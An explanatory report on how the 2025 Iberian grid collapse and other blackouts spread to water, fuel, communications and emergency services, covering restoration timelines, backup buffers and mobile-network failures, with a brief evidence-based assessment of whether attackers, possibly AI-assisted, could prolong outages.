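# How fast a grid blackout spreads to water, fuel, communications and health care, and what that implies for AI-enabled attacks

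## What is a blackout cascade, and why do other services follow the grid down?

A blackout is the loss of electric power over a wide area. The lights go out at once, but other services fail later. Phone masts fail when their batteries run down, waterworks when the pumps stop and the tanks empty, and hospitals if their generators run out of fuel. These later failures cause much of the harm in a long blackout, so engineers and emergency planners try to estimate how soon each service will fail. Those estimates also matter for judging deliberate attacks on a grid, including those that use AI. A phone mast's battery runs down at the same rate whether a storm, a wrong setting or an intruder cut the supply, so accidental blackouts provide much of the evidence about what an attack would do.

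Accounts of blackouts use the word "cascade" for two different processes. In a *cascading outage*, the loss of one line or generator overloads or disconnects others in the grid, and a whole region may lose power within seconds or minutes. In a *cross-sector cascade*, water, fuel, communications and health care fail over hours to weeks because the power is off. Confusing the two leads people to misjudge how much time there is to respond. Hospitals do not fail within 90 seconds just because the grid did, and the two days a city may have to refuel its generators come too late to stop the grid's collapse.

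### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid links power stations to customers through high-voltage transmission lines and lower-voltage local networks. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Operators monitor this balance using two quantities.

One is frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second. In Europe it is 50, and the big rotating generators across the continent all spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, it rises. The generators' heavy rotors resist changes in speed, a property called inertia, which gives the grid a few seconds to respond. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic devices begin *load shedding*, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

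The other is voltage, the electrical "pressure" that lets a point on the network pass energy along. Voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power. In an alternating-current system, some of the power does useful work, such as turning motors, while the reactive part only moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Long lines carrying little current tend to produce reactive power. Generators can absorb it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors, which operators connect when the voltage climbs too high.

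Equipment can burn out when frequency or voltage strays too far, so protection devices called relays disconnect it automatically, which engineers call "tripping". Rules set how much strain a power plant must tolerate before it may trip. In Spain, a plant on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network must stay connected indefinitely at up to 435 kV and for an hour at up to 440 kV, according to the government's June 2025 report on the Iberian blackout. A tripped plant is safe, but the grid loses whatever the plant was providing, which is how a cascading outage starts.

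In a textbook blackout cascade, the loss of one line overloads others. On 28 September 2003, a line carrying Swiss power to Italy arced to a tree and shut off automatically. Its current moved to the parallel lines, which overloaded in turn, and some 56 million people lost power. Operators guard against this with the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any single component.

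### Ninety seconds in Iberia

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025 followed a different path. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators, and published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. Mainland Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts (MW) of its demand and mainland Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the number of people who lost electricity at more than 50 million, while Pacheco's *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal*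 (2025) puts it at 60 million.

The trouble began half an hour earlier. Twice between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid's frequency and voltage began to swing rhythmically. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by switching more lines into the network and cutting Spain's exports. This left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors during the low-voltage phases of the swings. By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and staff had to switch the rest in by hand.

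The times below come from ENTSO-E, with details from Power Magazine and, for the final moment, La Moncloa.

| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 MW; voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
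| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage on the peninsula is zero |

The familiar figure of 90 seconds is measured from when the voltage started to climb, but only 33 seconds passed between the first large trip and the drop to zero.

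A modest drop in solar and wind output mattered so much because Spanish rules at the time had these plants run at a "fixed power factor", absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the local voltage. When their output fell, so did their absorption. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive to active power is about 0.2, so a 500 MW drop in output left roughly 100 MVAr of surplus reactive power on the network. The Granada trip then removed another 165 MVAr of absorption at once.

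The voltage then kept rising, because each plant that tripped had been helping to hold it down. Losing one plant raised the voltage at its neighbours, and some of those tripped too. Spain's rules made this worse by allowing the 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, the level at which plants could begin to disconnect. The rest of Europe keeps to 420 kV. Many relays had settings stricter than the rules allowed and tripped early. At Granada the 400 kV network was at only 417.9 kV just before the first big trip, below even the 420 kV limit, but relays often measure voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, where it can be higher.

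The automatic defences operated but did not help. Load shedding, which disconnects customers, is a remedy for too little generation. Here the problem was too much voltage, and disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. According to La Moncloa's report, load shedding may even have contributed to the collapse. More inertia would not have saved the grid either, according to the ENTSO-E panel's simulations. Operators could not have intervened in time. After the oscillations, the Spanish operator ordered another plant to start up for voltage control, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start and the grid collapsed within minutes.

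Accounts differ on who was at fault. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that an accumulation of circumstances had gone far beyond what is covered by the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. The government's committee put more weight on a shortage of plants able to control voltage, noting that the operator had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. The ENTSO-E panel declined to assign liability and found no single cause. The two Spanish accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a grid can pass the N-1 test in the usual calculations while operating so close to its voltage limits that one loss causes the next.

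The government also looked for a cyberattack. Six teams of investigators, more than 75 people in all, examined control centres and company networks. They found ordinary security weaknesses but no evidence that anyone had exploited them or carried out an attack. That finding covers only the organisations they examined, but the ENTSO-E panel explained the whole sequence through voltage, settings and slow switching, without needing an intruder. The Iberian blackout is therefore good evidence of how fast a grid can fall and what happens to a country afterwards, but it shows little about what attackers can do.

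Overvoltage may not remain a rare cause of blackouts. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Why other services follow the grid down

The cascading outage was over by 12:34. Protection devices at the French border had kept it from spreading further into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. But the cascade into other sectors was only starting. Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications were disrupted across much of the peninsula, and power took up to 12 hours to return in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

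In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted the ties between services into four types, which provide the usual vocabulary for this stage.

- **Physical.** One service needs a material product of another. A phone mast needs electricity.
- **Cyber.** One service needs information that another carries. A fuel terminal may have petrol in its tanks and still be unable to sell it, because the computers that handle billing are down. The example is from CISA's *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer by the US cybersecurity agency.
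- **Geographic.** Two services sit close together, so one event hits both. Rinaldi and colleagues give the case of a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge.
- **Logical.** One service affects another through human decisions, with no pipe, wire or shared location between them. When petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the roads jam.

Logical dependencies are the vaguest type. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that analysts use the category as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely include it in their assessments. But these dependencies matter in a blackout. If drivers hear that the power may stay off for days and all fill up on the first evening, the filling stations that still have generators run dry much sooner than they would at their normal rate of sales.

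A cross-sector cascade spreads mostly through physical and cyber ties. A pump stops because it has no electricity, and then a control room can no longer monitor its pumps because the phone network has failed too. Geographic ties make the records harder to interpret. If a hurricane floods a waterworks and also brings down the power lines, neither failure caused the other, and counting the dry taps as an effect of the blackout overstates what a blackout alone can do. An attack that cut the power but damaged nothing else would look more like the Iberian blackout, which happened in mild, sunny weather.

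Services can also depend on each other, which makes them *interdependent*. Telecommunications need power from the grid, and grid operators need telecommunications to coordinate a restart. In Iberia, voice systems failed at local network companies and power plants while staff were trying to restore power, which slowed the work.

### Buffer time and person-days

The cascade through other services is slower than the one within the grid because those services have more storage. The grid has only the energy in its spinning rotors, which lasts seconds. A waterworks has a tank, a phone mast has a battery and a hospital has a generator with some diesel. *Buffer time* is how long such stores keep a service running after it loses an input. In the simplest case, it is the amount stored divided by the rate of use, so a generator that burns 50 litres an hour from a 1,000-litre tank has a buffer of 20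 hours.

Backup supplies add up along a chain of dependent services. In an invented example, a waterworks has 12 hours of generator fuel, and a clinic has 24 hours of water in its own tank and 48 hours of fuel. If the grid fails at hour 0, the waterworks stops at hour 12 and the clinic runs out of water at hour 36, with 12 hours of diesel left. If power returns at hour 10, neither service stops. A service stops when the first of its inputs runs out, and its reserve of an input from another service starts to drain only when that service stops.

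Real buffers run out sooner when demand rises, and an untested battery or generator may not work. Buffers last longer if somebody refills them, but that takes a lorry, a driver, a depot that can pump fuel without mains power and a working phone to place the order, so one buffer often depends on several others. Regulators and planners can still set a minimum. The ENTSO-E panel recommended that grid operators and key power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication and remote monitoring that work in a blackout and do not rely on the public phone network.

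Blackouts can also be compared by size, measured in *person-days*. A person-day is one person without power for one day, and a blackout's total is the sum of the time each person went without power. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, score American outages in nearly the same way, multiplying duration by the largest number of customers affected. Their method overstates the total when power returns in stages, because it treats everyone as waiting until the end. It also counts customers, and a customer is usually a whole household or business. For the Iberian blackout, the same method would count all 50 million people as without power for the full 16 hours, or about 33 million person-days. The true total is lower because many people got their power back well before then.

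Person-days don't show whether an outage lasts longer than the buffer time of other services. A million person-days might mean 24 million people without power for an hour or 100,000 people without it for ten days. Nearly every tank and battery outlasts the one-hour outage, but in the ten-day outage most are empty within days unless someone refills or recharges them.

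## How long does the power stay off?

The length of an outage depends mostly on whether equipment was damaged. If relays disconnected the equipment in time to protect it, operators can usually bring the grid back within a day or a few days. If fire has burnt through cables or missiles have wrecked power stations, customers have to wait for repairs, which can take months. Operators have to restart even an undamaged grid in stages, because supply must match demand from the first second and there is almost no supply at the start. They rebuild the grid from small live sections, a process engineers call *restoration*.

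### Restarting a grid that still works

Control-room staff first find out which lines are dead, which power stations could run, and whether any equipment has failed. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the plants had tripped to protect their equipment, so most were fit to run again. The nuclear plants were an exception. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four Spanish reactors in operation, which had been producing nearly 3.4 gigawatts (GW), shut down safely, with emergency generators running their cooling systems, and took no part in the restart.

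The next step is the *black start*. A power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans, valves and controls before it can generate any, and it normally draws that power from the grid. A few stations can start without the grid. A hydroelectric plant needs little more than a battery or a small diesel generator to open its water gates, and some gas-fired plants keep diesel generators big enough to get a turbine spinning. Portugal relied on one of each, a 159 MW hydroelectric plant and a 990 MW gas plant kept outside the electricity market solely as a reserve.

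A grid can also restart using power from a neighbour that did not black out. The French operator had a line into Catalonia live again by 13:30, an hour after the collapse. It was sending 700 MW within minutes and later up to 2 GW, and Morocco supplied another 900 MW.

Once one plant is running, operators energise a line to the next plant, start it, and continue extending the live network. Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2025), in *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics*, call this phase backbone construction and place it between the black start and the reconnection of ordinary customers. Every line is lightly loaded during a restart, so the voltage tends to rise, as it did before the Iberian collapse. Operators therefore have to connect some customers as they go, although their main aim at this stage is to reach more power stations.

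They connect those customers in small blocks, because a small grid has very little inertia. When a new block of customers comes on, the frequency starts to fall at a rate that engineers estimate like this:

rate of fall (hertz per second) = 50 × added load ÷ (2 × H × size of the running plants)

Here 50 is the normal frequency, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning rotors could supply the plants' full output. Suppose H is 4 seconds, a plausible value, and the 159 MW hydroelectric plant is running alone. Adding 5 MW of customers makes the frequency fall at about 0.2 hertz per second, which the plant's controls can correct. Adding 30 MW makes it fall at about 1.2 hertz per second, so within a second it would drop below 49 hertz, where automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe. On a 30,000 MW grid, the same 30 MW would make it fall at only about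 0.006 hertz per second.

Portuguese operators worked within these limits. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes restoring power in steps of about 5 MW at first, then 10, then 30. Going faster risks another collapse, which the institute's Luís Seca says happened during the recovery. But Portugal had been using 5,900 MW before the blackout, and restoring that would take nearly 200 steps of 30 MW, so the steps have to grow as the live grid grows.

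Virginillo and colleagues tested what happens when a planner ignores frequency. On a standard nine-node model grid with 315 MW of demand, they had an optimiser choose the switching order that would serve the most energy in a fixed time. When the optimiser checked only whether the generators had enough capacity, it put 185 MW of demand on a single 200 MW generator before starting a second one. That sequence broke the frequency limits in a simulation that included frequency. Real operators tend to rely on rules of thumb, such as capping each new block of demand at a fixed fraction of the generation already running.

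Solar and wind plants are usually reconnected late in a restart, because their output changes with the weather and a small island of restored grid has no reserve to make up for a sudden drop. One European operator plans to run its early islands at 51 hertz so that solar plants stay off. In Iberia, the authorities let renewable plants reconnect only when the restart was well advanced.

Operators then have to connect the islands. Two live grids can connect safely only if their frequency and voltage match and their cycles line up. Otherwise, current surges between them and the relays trip again. Each connection gives the combined grid more inertia, which lets operators restore power in bigger steps, so restoration tends to speed up.

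### Why 16 hours was really 18

The table lists the steps of the Iberian recovery in order, in Spanish local time. The times come from Linnert and colleagues, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, and Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

| Time | Hours after the collapse | State of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | 1 | First line from France live again |
| 15:30 | 3 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
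| 23:00 | 10.5 | 70% of Spain's transmission substations live, 51% of its demand served |
| 00:22 | 12 | Portugal's transmission grid complete |
| 04:00 | 15.5 | Spain's transmission grid complete |
| 07:00 | 18.5 | 99.95% of Spain's demand served |

The usual figures of 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain are the times taken to restore the whole high-voltage network. Some Spanish customers waited longer. At 23:00 the share of substations that were live was much higher than the share of demand being served, because a live substation can supply its district only when enough generation is running. The time customers spent without power is therefore a better basis for estimating which batteries and tanks ran dry. For about half of Spain's demand, the outage lasted more than ten hours.

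Some users waited longer for power than others because of restoration priorities and geography. *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), an update issued during the blackout by the Portuguese grid operator REN, lists hospitals, security forces, airports and transport as priorities for reconnection. In thinly populated parts of Spain, local network companies had to restore more substations, spread further apart, to reconnect the same amount of demand.

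The Spanish government's committee concluded that the recovery could have been quicker, although European grid operators admired its speed. Several plants with a legal duty to start on their own could not do so stably, and joined in only after voltage reached them from another island, usually one supported by a foreign connection. Some companies could not operate their substations remotely, even after power had returned to them, and had to send crews by road. Phone failures slowed this work further. ENTSO-E's panel made recommendations on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection.

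Restoring power in about 18 hours is a good result for a collapse of that size. It happened on a mild spring day, with neighbouring grids still running on two sides and no one interfering.

### What damage adds

In the comparison below, the size of the blackout is a poor guide to its length.

| Outage | Cause | People without power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Overvoltage collapse, equipment intact | 50 to 60 million | About 18 hours for nearly all demand |
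| North-eastern United States and Ontario, August 2003 | Cascading outage, equipment largely intact | About 50 million | Up to 4 days in parts of the US; rotating cuts in Ontario for over a week |
| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | Arson on one cable bridge | About 100,000 | About 4.5 days, using a temporary line |
| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Hurricane damage across the island | About 3.3 million | About 11 months for the last customers |
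| Ukraine, since 2022 | Repeated missile and drone strikes | At times much of the country | No end date; cuts recur with new strikes |

The last column mixes different measures, and the final few customers can wait far longer than everyone else. This matters most for the 2003 blackout, when many places had power back within a day or two but the longest waits in the United States were four days, according to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it. Ontario's rotating cuts lasted longer because many of its nuclear reactors had shut down and needed days before they could run again, which left the province short of generation. Even when a collapse damages no equipment, a region can be short of power for a week if its plants are slow to restart.

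In Berlin, one district lost its connection even though the city had plenty of electricity and its grid never collapsed. Early on 3 January 2026, a fire on a cable bridge cut the lines to several substations, leaving about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses without power, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), a log kept by the local grid company, Stromnetz Berlin. The outage also affected 74 care homes and was the city's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) from OSW, a Warsaw research centre.

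The district needed a new route for the power, so a black start was no use here. Crews dug pits in the streets, cut into the local 10 kV cables and joined them to parts of the network that were still live. This restored power to about 10,000 households in one neighbourhood, most of them within a day and a half. Generators supplied care homes and other priority sites. The company built a temporary high-voltage line for everyone else and began switching customers over on the morning of 7 January. It says it restored power within 100 hours, but according to its log, nearly everybody had power after about 104 hours, and the last customers after about 111.

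Some Berlin customers waited much longer than others for power to return. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026) reports that by 12:45 on 6 January all 74 care homes had power again, while some 24,700 households did not. More than half of the affected households therefore went over three days without electricity. The Berlin blackout totalled at most about 435,000 person-days without power, compared with 33 million for the Iberian blackout by the same method. But the typical affected household in Berlin was without power for several times as long as the typical one in Spain, and a service with two days of backup would have failed in Berlin and survived in Spain.

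Power can also return long before the damage is repaired. Stromnetz Berlin put a second temporary line into service on 9 January, so that the district no longer relied on a single line. It planned to finish restoring the original cables by the end of 2026 and to keep adding connections until 2030.

Hurricane Maria did this kind of damage across Puerto Rico, bringing down lines, many of them in steep country, and leaving about 3.3 million people without power. More than three months later, only a little over half of customers had it back. The last customers got power back in August 2018, and many of the storm's deaths came during those months. The island's utility was bankrupt, had few spare parts and no neighbouring grid to draw on, and had to bring in crews and materials by sea or air.

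These outages differ in length because operators are waiting for different things. In a restart, they wait minutes or hours for generators to warm up and for frequency to settle after each switching step. After physical damage, they wait for crews, passable roads and parts. Utilities can easily store or borrow poles and ordinary cable, but not large transformers or power station equipment, which manufacturers build to order and often take more than a year to deliver. Until the replacement arrives, engineers look for a way to work around the missing equipment, as they did in Berlin. If there isn't one, the region has to ration the power it has.

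### Repairing a grid under attack

Ukraine has the longest modern record of repairing a grid while an enemy keeps hitting it. The main account used here, *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025), was published by a defence research centre in Tallinn and draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and engineers, who have reason to present their own work well. According to the study, Russia has concentrated more on power stations since the winter of 2023–24, which are slower and more expensive to restore than other parts of the grid. By early summer 2024 Ukraine had lost over half of its pre-invasion generating capacity, but its power system had not collapsed.

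One reason is that the country started with far more capacity than it needed. Another is that it connected to the continental European grid in March 2022, which let it import power. Scheduled cuts to customers covered the rest of the shortage. If a grid can supply only 75% of demand and shares the shortfall equally, each customer loses power for about six hours a day. Such cuts are miserable and do real harm over a winter, but most backup batteries can last six hours and then recharge. This keeps many buffers from running out, as they would in a continuous blackout of the same total size.

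Repeated attacks lengthen repairs because they add new damage while crews are still fixing the old. Suppose strikes have damaged 100 pieces of equipment and crews can fix 10 a day. With no further strikes, they finish in 10 days. If new strikes damage another 5 a day, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a day and the job takes 20 days. At 9 a day it takes 100 days, and at 10 it never ends. With 9 new items a day, doubling the repair rate to 20 cuts the job from 100 days to about 9. Real repairs are less regular, since crews wait for parts and fix the most important items first, but this arithmetic explains why Ukraine's repair capacity mattered so much.

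Jermalavičius and colleagues attribute the system's survival partly to a much larger repair capacity and foreign aid. They advise grid companies and power producers to keep skilled repair staff on their own payrolls. Companies tend to outsource that work in peacetime, and in wartime the army wants the same people. They also propose a European system of mutual assistance to supply equipment for restoration, so that a country under attack does not depend on its own stores.

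Manual operation can restore power when remote controls are attacked or fail, but not when a transformer has burnt out. After a cyberattack in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Spanish crews did much the same in 2025 when their remote controls failed. This works as long as the equipment is sound, enough people know how to operate it, and somebody can tell them when to switch.

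### Could an attacker keep the power off for weeks?

In *Weathering the Storm* (2026), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, former US assistant secretary of defense Paul Stockton argues that the record of past blackouts may be too reassuring. Cascades such as Iberia's all happened without an enemy making them worse. Stockton considers an adversary, chiefly China, that starts a cascading outage with cyber and physical attacks and then keeps attacking, so that restoration takes weeks. He also expects AI to help attackers create and spread disturbances. He proposes splitting the American grid into large prepared islands before a cascade can cross it.

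There is good support for part of the claim that an attacker could prolong a blackout. The early hours of a restart are fragile. In Iberia, electrical islands collapsed and lines tripped again without an attack, black-start plants that were supposed to work did not, and operators depended on phones that were failing. An attacker active in those hours could plausibly have extended the outage from 18 hours to several days. The war in Ukraine shows that a state with missiles and drones can keep a country short of power for years.

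No attacker has yet brought down a large grid and kept it down. Russia's war on Ukraine comes closest, but Ukraine rationed power and its grid did not collapse, even against an enemy with far more firepower than most. That campaign is also evidence about explosives rather than cyberattacks. If a cyberattack left equipment intact, crews could bypass the computers and operate it manually, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. To stretch that outage to weeks, an attacker would have to keep finding ways back in while defenders hunted for them. American grids are larger and more automated than Ukraine's was then, so manual operation might be harder and slower there. It is hard to say how much slower, because no operator has had to carry out a black start (restarting a grid after a total shutdown) on that scale against an active attacker.

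Planning for weeks without power is reasonable if an attacker can physically destroy equipment faster than crews can replace it. If the attack is only through computers, the evidence so far supports expecting an outage of hours, or several days if the restart goes badly.

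## How soon do phones, internet and emergency calls fail?

Home internet fails as soon as the power does. Mobile service lasts longer because masts have batteries, but most of those run out within two to eight hours. The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 lasted long enough to drain most mast batteries. Several companies were tracking phone signals and internet traffic at the time, so we can follow the failure almost hour by hour.

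### What one message needs

A phone sends a message by radio to a mast. The message then travels over a fibre or radio link, called backhaul, to the operator's core network, the servers that identify customers and route their calls and data. From there it crosses other companies' networks to a data centre that runs the messaging service, then takes a similar route to the other person's phone.

All of these links have to work at once. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025), the Valencia telecommunications professor Héctor Esteban González notes that a phone connected to a working mast can still be unable to send anything because equipment in another district has no power.

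| Link | Usual backup |
|---|---|
| Home fibre terminal and router | None, unless the household has bought a battery unit |
| Mobile phone | About 20 hours if fully charged, including 7 with the screen on |
| Mast | Batteries for 2 to 8 hours, plus generators at critical sites |
| Backhaul and routers | Varies; in Iberia some seem to have failed after about 5 hours |
| Core network | Diesel generators at one or two protected sites |
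| Data centre | 15 minutes on batteries alone, up to 48 hours with stored fuel |

The figures for phones, masts and core networks come from INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. The data-centre range comes from *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures spread to the internet. The range is an assumption based on an industry standard and one company's statement, because firms that rent out server space don't publish their backup times.

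### Why home broadband stops at once

An old copper telephone line carried power from the exchange, which had batteries, so a simple desk phone often worked through a local power cut. A fibre line carries only light, so the box that turns the light into an electrical signal needs mains power, as does the router. A household can therefore lose its connection in a power cut even while the operator's network is working.

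*Sin Luz, Sin Internet* (Belson, 2025) reports traffic figures from Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites. In the first 30 minutes of the blackout, total traffic fell 66% in Spain and 60% in Portugal, and traffic on the home network of the Portuguese operator MEO fell 92%. Some of that drop came from televisions and desktop computers switching off, which traffic data cannot distinguish from routers losing power.

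The network behind those homes was still mostly running. Networks announce blocks of internet addresses so that the rest of the world can reach them, and only about 1.2% of Portugal's IPv4 blocks (the older type) disappeared at first, according to Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025). *SPARC* found that eight operators kept their Iberian data centres running, but customers whose routers were off couldn't reach them, and traffic fell by 33% to 70% at four major exchange points, where networks hand data to each other.

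### How mobile coverage fell

Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app, collects background readings of whether phones have any signal. Its analyst Luke Kehoe used them to reconstruct the day in Portugal (*From Vulnerability to Resilience*, 2025) and Spain (*How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, 2025). The table combines the two and counts time from the collapse, at 12:33 in Spain and 11:33 in Portugal, where clocks are an hour behind.

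| Hours after the collapse | Portugal | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Under 0.1% of users without signal | Under 0.5% |
| 0.5 | Small city sites without batteries already dead | Share without signal well above normal |
| 2 | Over 10% of users | About 12% on the worst-affected operator |
| 4 | Over 90% on the operator DIGI | Growth has slowed; masts with bigger batteries still running |
| 8 to 9.5 | More than one user in three at the evening peak; almost 70% on Vodafone | Peak, with over half of users cut off in many regions |
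| 12.5 | Under 5% on Vodafone | Outages continue in Andalusia and Galicia |
| 17.5 | DIGI still badly affected | Over half of users still cut off in parts of Andalusia |

The Spanish curve rose quickly, flattened for a few hours and then climbed again. From this shape, rather than from operators' equipment records, Kehoe infers that operators had fitted batteries in tiers of perhaps two, four and six hours, and that each tier caused a wave of failures as it ran out. This agrees with INESC TEC's range of two to eight hours. Four hours is also the minimum that Spain's government plans to require for 75% of the population, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026).

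The shared equipment that connects phone masts to the wider internet seems to have lasted about five hours in some places. Orange Maroc, a Moroccan operator that gets its international traffic through Spain, went down completely about four and a half hours after the collapse, although Morocco never lost power. *Lunes Sin Luz* (Madory, 2025) reports that the Angolan provider ZAP lost a Portuguese supplier at nearly the same moment. An hour later, the number of internet addresses that Portuguese networks announced began to fall faster, which Cloudflare suggests was because backup power ran out. A Starlink ground site in Madrid also went down, and all four events happened within about an hour of each other. None of these companies has confirmed how long its batteries lasted, but the timing looks more like empty batteries than coincidence.

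### Why MEO held up

Signal loss varied widely among the four Portuguese operators. At the worst point, just over 16% of MEO's customers had no signal, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and over 90% at DIGI.

All four operators switched off 5G to save battery power. 5G radios use more power than anything else on a mast, two to three times as much as a basic 4G radio. If a mast ran only one of each, switching off 5G would make a four-hour battery last 12 to 16 hours. Real masts also power other radios and cooling, so they gain much less. Since all four switched off 5G, this can't explain the gap between them.

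Kehoe attributes the difference between operators to the size and spread of their batteries. MEO had large batteries at a large share of its masts, and Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* notes that the company had invested heavily in backup. Vodafone's battery capacity was uneven across its sites, so its coverage fell in steps. NOS and Vodafone share equipment in the countryside but run separate equipment in towns. NOS did much better than Vodafone, which suggests that it had better batteries at the sites it ran alone.

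DIGI's collapse probably had a cause beyond empty mast batteries. Its network was new, lean and concentrated on city rooftops, where there is little room for batteries. But if that had been the only problem, coverage should have returned with the mains, as Vodafone's did from 20:00. DIGI's customers were cut off for more than a day. Kehoe suspects that the core network in Lisbon failed, either because it lacked power or had no second site to take over. INESC TEC's experts knew of no major core-network problems that day, although they mention phones that needed restarting before they would reconnect. If Kehoe is right, bigger batteries on DIGI's masts would not have kept its service running.

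### Congestion and power loss

Phone calls can also fail because too many people are using the network. The two problems are easy to confuse because the call doesn't go through in either case, but congestion comes first.

When home broadband failed, people switched to their phones. Traffic on MEO's mobile network was up 133% within 30 minutes, according to Belson, then started falling in the following hour and eventually dropped to about half its normal level. If demand rises by that much while a quarter of the masts are out, each remaining mast faces about three times its usual load. Switching off 5G saves battery power but worsens the congestion by removing capacity.

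The Azores have their own power supply and did not lose power in the mainland blackout, but their mobile networks were still congested. RTP Açores' *Apagão no continente provoca constrangimentos nas comunicações nos Açores* reported that day that the only phone trouble on the islands came from the rush of people onto those networks.

On the mainland, connection quality reached its lowest point hours before coverage did. The share of Spanish users with a usable connection, meaning at least 5 megabits per second down and 1 up, fell from over 90% in the morning to a low of 40% at about 15:00, according to Ookla figures in TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*. Loss of signal peaked between 21:00 and 22:00. Masts losing power and 5G switch-offs contributed to the afternoon low along with congestion, but the six-hour gap is hard to explain with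 batteries alone.

Vodafone ranked best in Portugal in the same Ookla data, even though almost 70% of its customers had no signal. This is probably because speed tests can only come from phones that still have a connection, so an operator that loses most of its masts can score well on the few that remain.

### Calling 112

Portugal's communications regulator, ANACOM, found that people on fixed lines had severe difficulty reaching 112, the European emergency number. Calls to 112 still worked wherever at least one mobile network did, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency summary of the regulator's report. An emergency call can use any operator's mast, so a DIGI customer could still call an ambulance from a street with MEO coverage.

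That rule must have helped many people. At the worst moment, about one MEO customer in six had no signal. If MEO's customers are spread across the country much like everyone else's, then at most about one phone in six was out of range of every mast, and probably fewer, since some places that lost MEO still had NOS. Some districts were worse than this average, and the estimate leaves out phones with flat batteries and calls that failed because of congestion.

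Emergency calls also depend on the services that answer them. Portugal's ambulance service, INEM, ran its telephones and computers on generators and asked the public to call only in emergencies, to avoid overloading the system, according to RTP Madeira. In the Spanish city of Málaga, the direct lines to the police and fire service did not work normally, so civil protection staff relayed messages between 112 and the city's emergency centre, the city council reported.

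Madrid's 112 service opened 5,872 cases between the collapse and 10:00 the next morning, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso anuncia que ayer y hoy no computarán para las gestiones* (2025). The count excludes callers whose phones could not reach a mast, so the number of unreported emergencies is unknown.

ANACOM recommended minimum backup times for each part of the network, more than one route for 112 calls, and direct connections between every mobile operator and the emergency call centres.

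### Which networks kept working

FM radio did best, mostly because it needs few transmitters. INESC TEC's experts saw no apparent failures in Portugal. One FM transmitter covers tens of kilometres, so the public station Antena 1 reaches the whole country with about 40 of them, and the main ones have generators. A mobile operator may need up to 5,000 base stations. A battery radio can also run for up to 50 hours. But FM only works in one direction, so broadcasters can use it to tell people where to find water, but people can't use it to make emergency calls. Many newer smartphones also have no FM receiver.

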